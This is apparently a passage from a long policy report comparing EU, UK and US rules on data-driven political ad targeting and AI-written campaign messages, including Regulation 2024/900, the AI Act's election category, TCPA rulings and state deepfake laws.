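PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X* reports that the Commission aimed the ads at Dutch-speaking users in the Netherlands. It excluded people who had interacted with keywords including "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland" and religious terms. The privacy group noyb, which filed a complaint, argued that the keywords were proxies for political views and that the Commission wanted to reach only liberal or left-leaning users.

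The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Commission had used sensitive data without a legal basis. The institutions have their own data protection law, but it treats political opinions much as the GDPR does. Excluding people based on keywords that served as proxies for political opinions was enough to break that law, even though the keywords didn't directly state anyone's opinions. A party that used a language model to remove likely opponents from an ad's audience would face the same objection.

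noyb complained in November 2023, and the EDPS issued a reprimand on December 13, 2024, almost 15 months after the ads had ended, according to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*. With the same delay, a decision about a candidate's ads would come long after the election. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) quotes a comment that the EDPS could have imposed a ban, but that a fine was unlikely under the rules for EU institutions.

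### What Regulation 2024/900 adds

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, defines political advertising broadly. Any message from a party, candidate, officeholder or campaign organization can count unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is designed to influence an election, referendum or law and is likely to do so. Personal opinions, unpaid editorial content and official information about how to vote don't count.

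An advertiser may use personal data to target political ads online only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It collected the data from the person.
2. The person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions.

The first condition rules out purchased consumer data and seems to rule out targeting based on an official voter list, since the state collects that data. Under the second, a party can't treat a public post as consent. The third applies even if the voter agrees to the profiling, because the preamble says advertisers can't rely on the GDPR's exceptions. The regulation also bans targeting anyone the advertiser knows to be at least a year below voting age.

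Suppose 50,000 people have given a party their age and town and agreed to targeted political emails. The party could have a language model write to the students about bus fares and to the retired about pensions. But it couldn't have the model guess which of them were wavering Green voters and write to them differently.

Parties don't need to meet the three conditions when they write to members, former members or newsletter subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose "the recipients and the messages they receive". This exemption covers a newsletter sent to every member, but a party would need consent to send each member a different email based on that member's job and interests.

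Publishers must label each political ad, name its sponsor and state whether it was targeted. A linked notice must give the cost, the source of the money and the election concerned. The publisher must keep this notice for seven years. Whoever targets an ad must also explain which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data were used and whether AI helped to target or deliver it. The regulation doesn't require anyone to disclose that AI wrote the ad.

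National authorities can fine those who break the labeling rules up to 6% of annual income or turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting rules and can issue fines at the GDPR's higher level, up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The labeling rules mainly cover paid services. If a party's own staff write and send its emails, the targeting rules apply but the labeling rules don't. If the party pays a company to write and send texts, both probably apply. Companies that provide only supporting services, such as printing or computing, are exempt if they don't directly influence the content. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover a company whose language model writes the messages.

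The targeting rules apply only to online advertising, a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. Email must be included, because the exception for newsletters would otherwise be pointless. Text messages are less certain. Printed letters like the ones in the Kentucky primary fall outside these rules, but the GDPR would still cover the personal data used to write them.

### Meta and Google leave the market

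Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025, four days before the regulation fully applied. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". Google also stopped carrying political ads in the EU. Politicians can still post on these companies' platforms, but they can't pay to reach more people.

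Meta could in theory have offered political ads without targeting, but the regulation also restricts the use of personal data by the algorithm that chooses who sees each ad. Meta's complaint about complexity is therefore plausible, though the company also had a commercial interest in defending personalized advertising.

Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the withdrawal hurt mainstream parties most. It found that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online political ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent around ten times as much, and the two largest centrist parties each spent about five times as much.

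By the Saxony-Anhalt state election in September 2026, all parties' digital ad spending was effectively zero. Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped shape the result, but it has no comparable election with ads to support that claim. Any effect was probably small, since earlier experiments found that ads move vote choice only slightly. In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026), Dachwitz is more positive about the campaigns in eastern Germany, which seem to have become more varied without the ads. But Dachwitz also thinks social media algorithms now matter more and reward populism.

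The platforms have not kept all political ads out. A few hundred ads mentioning German parties got past Meta's ban, though they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing in September, and that Meta rejects such ads when it learns of them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce their rules on political ads and coordinated fake activity during Hungary's April 2026 election. An advertiser who evades a ban by not declaring an ad as political also avoids the label that would tell voters who paid for it.

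Public oversight has been slow to develop as well. The Commission published guidelines on applying the regulation only two days before it took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. A public database of online political ads opened a year later, on October 12, 2026, as a voluntary pilot for publishers (The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, 2026). By then, two of the biggest sellers of such ads had left the market.

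### The AI Act's election category

The AI Act treats AI systems as products and sets special requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. Their suppliers must assess and reduce the risks, show that the systems work as intended and allow for human oversight. The high-risk category includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people don't see directly, such as tools that "organise, optimise or structure political campaigns from an administrative or logistical point of view".

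The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply this. A system must be meant to influence voters, but it doesn't have to succeed. The effect can be on turnout as well as the choice of candidate. It doesn't matter whether a party, an advocacy group or someone else uses the system. The table applies the draft to three kinds of campaign tool, two of them in two versions.

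| Tool | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Message generator whose output the party reviews and sends | No |
| Message generator that also sends the messages | Probably |
| List-ranking tool that chooses whom volunteers should phone | Probably not |
| List-ranking tool that chooses who sees an online political ad | Yes |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade voters | Yes |

The Commission's reasoning about the message generator is weak. The Commission says that a system for drafting political slogans and messages isn't intended to influence an election, although that is the purpose of a campaign slogan. A better reason for leaving it out would be that party staff handle the software's output before it reaches voters. But elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that human involvement doesn't change whether a system belongs in a high-risk category.

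If a party used an AI text generator to write 50,000 individual emails, had staff approve them in bulk and sent them with separate software, the generator might remain outside the category. OpenAI's rules forbid this use. If the generator and the mailing software were parts of one system, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the draft assesses linked components together.

The gap is larger for tools that rank voters for campaigns to contact. A voter whom a model has ranked as persuadable may get a call from a volunteer but doesn't see the score or the list behind it. The draft explicitly excludes software that predicts which past donors will give again, and software that produces a phone list looks similar. Yet the draft includes software that optimizes ad targeting, even though the voter sees only the ad. The same score could therefore be high-risk when used to choose an ad's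 audience but not when used to choose whom to call.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) sensibly proposes classifying tools that analyze voter data as high-risk if their output feeds directly into efforts to influence voters. This would cover tools that produce campaign phone lists but not academic research.

The clearest high-risk case is a chatbot built to persuade voters, which the Commission uses as an example. A company that sells such a bot would have to meet the high-risk duties, and so would a party that built its own from an open-weight model. General-purpose chatbots are outside the category if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. EPD notes that a chatbot without such safeguards might be included, and asks the Commission to clarify which safeguards are enough.

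None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The new date for this category is December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, and France will elect a president before then. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, so the classifications in the table could still change. A separate duty to tell people they are talking to an AI has applied since August 2026, and the draft confirms that it covers campaign chatbots.

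### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but neither Regulation 2024/900 nor the AI Act is part of British law. Meta's withdrawal also applied only to the EU, so British parties can still buy targeted ads on Facebook.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 gives parties more freedom to use personal data than the GDPR alone. It lists activity that "supports or promotes democratic engagement" among the public-interest reasons for using personal data without consent. Campaigning, surveys and fundraising can all qualify. The provision covers ordinary data such as names, addresses and ages, but the use must still be necessary and parties must explain it to voters.

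A provision of the act lets registered parties record or infer people's political opinions without consent when their political activities require it, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A voter can stop a party from doing this by writing to it. A British party could therefore have a language model estimate each voter's support and use the estimates to plan its canvassing. The provision doesn't cover other sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or health.

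The Conservative Party went beyond that limit before the 2019 election. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audited seven parties and reported in November 2020 that the Conservatives had bought estimates of the ethnicity, religion and country of origin of 10 million voters, based on their names. Elizabeth Denham, the information commissioner at the time, later told members of Parliament that collecting the ethnicity data had been illegal. The party deleted the data. The audits also found that parties needed to tell voters more clearly how they combined and analyzed voters' information. The ICO made recommendations but issued no fines. A party could now use a language model to make the same guesses from a list of names, without a specialist supplier.

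Parties face a stricter rule for campaign emails and texts, which they generally need consent to send. A British group therefore couldn't lawfully copy the Wisconsin campaign by texting a million people who had never agreed to hear from it. In 2021 the ICO fined the Conservatives for sending marketing emails to 51 people without valid consent, but the fine was £10,000, which would hardly deter a national party.

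A bill that lapsed when the 2024 election was called would have made it easier for parties to use personal data for democratic engagement and let ministers relax the consent rule for political messages. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left out both changes. It let charities, but not parties, email their supporters without prior consent in some cases. It also raised the maximum fine for unlawful marketing messages from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

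## The United States: which rules reach an AI-written message to a voter

An American campaign usually doesn't need a voter's consent before it sends a campaign text, whereas a British party generally does. No general federal law limits how an American campaign uses personal data to decide what the text says.

Suppose a House campaign has bought the cell phone number of Dana, who has never contacted it. The campaign uses a language model to guess from her age, address and voting record that she worries about rent, and to write her a text that names the candidate, accurately describes a housing bill the candidate supports and asks if she has questions. The campaign sends different texts to another 50,000 voters, and a chatbot answers the replies. OpenAI's contract forbids this, but it is probably legal in most of the country. The laws that come closest to applying cover cloned voices, random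 dialing, fake images and lies, none of which Dana's text involves.

### Buying and using Dana's data

The FTC punished Cambridge Analytica for obtaining data by deception. Dana's campaign deceived nobody when it bought her number from a data company.

About 20 states have general privacy laws that let residents see, correct and delete information about themselves, but most of these laws cover only businesses or exempt nonprofits. California's law applies to for-profit companies, and Virginia amended its law in 2022 to explicitly exempt political organizations. Colorado's law doesn't exempt nonprofits, but it covers only organizations that do business in the state or offer commercial products there. A campaign could argue that it does neither.

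Some of these laws do apply to the company that sold the number. If Dana lives in California, she can tell data companies to delete what they hold about her. But the companies may keep information that came from public records, and the law doesn't require a campaign to delete a number it has already bought.

States also restrict the use of their official voter lists. California, for example, allows political, academic and journalistic uses but not commercial ones, so a campaign may use the state's list to contact Dana about a candidate. Federal law requires candidates to report the names of people who give them larger sums, and it bars anyone from using those reports to ask the donors for money. If the campaign had found Dana in a rival's report, it could ask her to vote for its candidate but could not ask her for $20.

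### Sending the text

The main federal law on unwanted calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It requires consent before anyone calls a cell phone with an autodialer or with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". People can sue for $500 per violation, or $25 million for 50,000 messages.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024) notes that this holds even if a live agent is controlling the voice. So the campaign would need Dana's consent to have an AI voice phone her. But the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts hearing private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the act, so a judge could disagree with this ruling.

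The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on recorded voices don't apply to a purely written text, and they may not apply to a text with a voice recording attached. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard an unrequested text with a video that downloaded automatically to his phone. He sued because the video contained a recorded voice. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in January 2026. It held that a text counts as a "call", but that the committee had not begun this call with a recorded voice, because Howard had to press play (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026)). One judge dissented, arguing that the act covers any call that uses such a voice, whenever it plays (Orrick's *Ninth Circuit rules Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not prohibit texts*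 (2026)). By the majority's reasoning, the campaign could send Dana a video in which an AI voice greets her by name.

Under the remaining rule, autodialed political texts require consent and manually sent ones do not, according to the FCC's *Rules for Political Campaign Calls and Texts*. The Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that a device is an autodialer only if it can store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator, as Constitutional Law Reporter's *US Supreme Court Sides with Facebook in TCPA Case* (2021) explains. A campaign that chooses voters from a list doesn't need such a generator, so it can text them automatically without using an autodialer. More careful targeting therefore takes a campaign further from the conduct the law restricts.

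Joining the national do-not-call list wouldn't help Dana either, because it covers only attempts to sell goods or services. In July 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled that people can't sue under the do-not-call rules over texts, even those from sellers. The court reasoned that "telephone call" meant communication by sound in 1991, since the first text message wasn't sent until 1992 (Steptoe, *Seventh Circuit issues first-in-the-nation appellate court decision*, 2026).

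Dana can reply "STOP", which the FCC says campaigns should honor. State law may protect her further. Most states have their own autodialer rules, and some ban automated texts in most circumstances, according to the Alliance for Justice's *Rules of Robocalling* (2025). State laws are the delivery rules most likely to stop the campaign.

### Naming the sponsor

In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to write rules on AI in campaign ads. The FEC declined in September 2024 by a vote of 3 to 1, with two abstentions. It then voted 5 to 1 to approve guidance that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The FEC's chairman stressed that the guidance was non-binding and created no new prohibition, according to the AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in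 the use of AI*. The ban mainly covers campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent or raise money in someone else's name, so it probably doesn't apply to Dana's text, which names its real sender.

Federal rules also require campaigns to state who paid for their public advertising. For letters, phone banks and emails, the requirement starts at 500 messages that are identical or "substantially similar". Messages that differ only in details such as the recipient's name, job or location count as similar. But if a language model writes to Dana about rent and to her neighbor about veterans' hospitals, using different arguments, the two messages may not be similar enough to count. A campaign could then send thousands of individually written emails without reaching the threshold. The requirement was already weak for text messages, because the FEC exempted short ones in 2002 on the grounds that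 a disclaimer would barely fit.

### Deepfakes and false statements

States have been far more active than the federal government, but mostly against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In August 2026, 29 states had laws in effect against election deepfakes, and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more states, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban these deepfakes for a period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the rest require a label. Some states also let people sue over the use of their face or voice, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

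These laws don't cover Dana's text because it imitates nobody's face or voice. California's labeling law for political committees covers AI-generated images, audio and video. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) covers text too, but only if the sender uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". It also exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text.

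Another North Dakota law could matter more if the chatbot gets something wrong. The law makes it a crime to publish a false political ad "knowingly, or with reckless disregard for its truth", and the state extended it to text messages, as KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* reports. Dana's first text is true, but if she asks a follow-up question and the chatbot invents a statistic, a prosecutor could argue that the campaign was reckless to use a system it knew made things up. The prosecution might still fail, because in 2014 the federal appeals court that covers North Dakota struck down a Minnesota law against false claims about ballot measures.

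### Telling Dana that she is texting a machine

According to Javaid, campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. For North Dakota, this is hard to reconcile with the state's labeling law, which exempts text, unless the campaign also sends an AI-generated voice or likeness.

California's bot law, as passed in 2018, bans using a bot to communicate online with people in California to influence their vote, if the user intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. Users who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable.

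Under that wording, the campaign might not violate the law even if it signed Dana's text with an invented volunteer's name. The name would mislead her about who was writing, but the campaign could argue that it had not deceived her about the content, since everything in the text about the candidate was true. The law also defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it is unclear whether it covers ordinary text messages. A cautious campaign would disclose anyway, since adding a short phrase takes almost no effort.

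Chatbot laws in other states mostly protect consumers. Maine's, for example, applies to trade and commerce, which don't include asking for a vote. None of these laws would require the campaign to tell Dana why it thinks she worries about rent, though most people would probably want to know that.

### What the First Amendment allows

Legislators can't simply extend these laws to all tailored messages, because courts give political speech the strongest First Amendment protection. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little speech as necessary.

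Deepfake laws have often failed that test. In September 2024 the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued California on the day its governor signed a law against deceptive election content. The creator objected that candidates, officials and anyone who saw the videos could sue over them from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it (court order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024)). A judge blocked the law within weeks, though the state's separate labeling rule for committees stayed in force (Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024)). In August 2025 the same court struck down another California law, which would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported.

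The Montana case is more relevant to Dana's text because it involved a labeling requirement rather than a ban. A political committee, Accountability in State Government, sent flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state began investigating. Montana's law required a disclaimer on AI-generated depictions in the 60 days before an election if the sender meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

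Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on September 16, 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she accepted that protecting elections is a compelling purpose but found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was too broad. The order is preliminary, and Montana can still enforce the law against everyone except the committee and Dan Bartel, the former Republican legislator who coordinates its ads.

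Minnesota's deepfake ban has survived legal challenges so far, but no court has ruled that it is constitutional. An appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). In a separate challenge by X Corp., a judge found in December 2025 that the company had not shown the law could harm it. X amended its complaint, and by September the state was again asking the court to dismiss the case.

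A ban on truthful, tailored texts would be harder to defend than any of these laws, since the state couldn't argue that it was preventing deception. Three earlier Supreme Court decisions suggest what might survive:

- In 2010 the Court upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves, which favors a short AI notice on all automated campaign messages, whatever they say. Montana's label applied only to some messages, depending on whether they were meant to hurt a candidate.
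- In 2011 it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using data on doctors' prescriptions for marketing, partly because the law let others use the same data. A law that stopped only campaigns from using personal data could fail for the same reason. A privacy law that covered everyone would have a better chance.
- In 2020 it heard a challenge from the AAPC, the political consultants' association, which wanted to make automated political calls to cell phones. The Court struck down an exception for collectors of government debt and kept the ban for everyone else, so rules about how a message arrives can bind campaigns if they ignore its content.

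### Should the law do more?

The strongest argument for restricting the use of data is that it is invasive. Dana never gave the campaign her number, and she can't see or correct its guesses about her.

Individual texts are also hard for outsiders to check. A reporter can watch a television ad and ask whether the candidate told another audience the opposite, but nobody outside the campaign sees all 50,000 texts. A candidate could promise renters a cap on rent increases and promise landlords there would be no cap, and each text would sound reasonable on its own. A public archive of campaign messages would address this better than an AI label, though it would have to leave out personal details.

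The argument that personal data lets campaigns manipulate voters is weaker, because such data made the chatbots in the British experiments only slightly more persuasive. A law based mainly on this argument would definitely limit speech in order to prevent a small and uncertain harm.

Supporters of targeting reply that it helps candidates reach people whom campaigns usually ignore. A campaign with a limited budget sends its volunteers to people who vote regularly and are easy to talk to. With software, it can also afford to contact first-time voters or answer someone who reads only Vietnamese. OpenAI bans scaled campaign messaging but says that AI tools can widen participation across languages and education levels. Aaron Sheeks, the head of the texting company Akillion, told Javaid that the company aims to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter".

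This is a good argument for cheap texting but a weaker one for secret profiles. To write to someone in Vietnamese, a campaign only needs to know which language the person prefers, and it can ask. Campaigns can use the same scores to find neglected voters or to skip those they consider unlikely to vote, and the texting companies have published no evidence about which happens more often. As in Canada, a right to see and correct a profile would preserve most of the benefits, but requiring consent for the first contact would not.

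### Proposals still open in December 2026

| Proposal | Would it change the answer for Dana's text? |
|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, in the US Senate | No, because the text is not deceptive |
| Federal deepfake bill that House Democrats plan for 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| FCC rules on AI-generated calls and texts, proposed in 2024 | Only if the campaign used an autodialer |
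| New Jersey proposal on AI election information | Possibly, by requiring a disclosure |

The Senate bill would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first. House Democrats, who won a majority in November, had told Axios that they would push a bill against election deepfakes if they won the House.

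The FCC's proposal comes closer, because its definition of an "AI-generated call" includes texts written by large language models. But a campaign would have to disclose its use of AI only for autodialed texts, and it would do so when asking for consent, not in the message itself (Federal Register (2024)). Since the campaign doesn't need Dana's consent, she would never see the notice. The FCC also pointed out that the 1991 act doesn't cover technology that answers incoming calls, which may exclude a chatbot that only responds to voters' replies.

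New Jersey's proposal is the most likely to affect the text. Javaid reported in July that it would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election-related information, which might include a description of a candidate's housing bill. If so, Dana would learn that the campaign had used AI to write to her, but the campaign could still use the same data to write the same message.

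Congress could also override state AI laws, which Public Citizen has urged it not to do while there are no federal protections to replace them. An override would change little for Dana's text, since few of those laws apply to it, but it could block a state like New Jersey from adding a disclosure rule.

None of the four proposals would limit the campaign's use of Dana's age, address and voting record. A general federal privacy law could, but only if Congress applied it to political committees. Most states have chosen not to do so in their own privacy laws.
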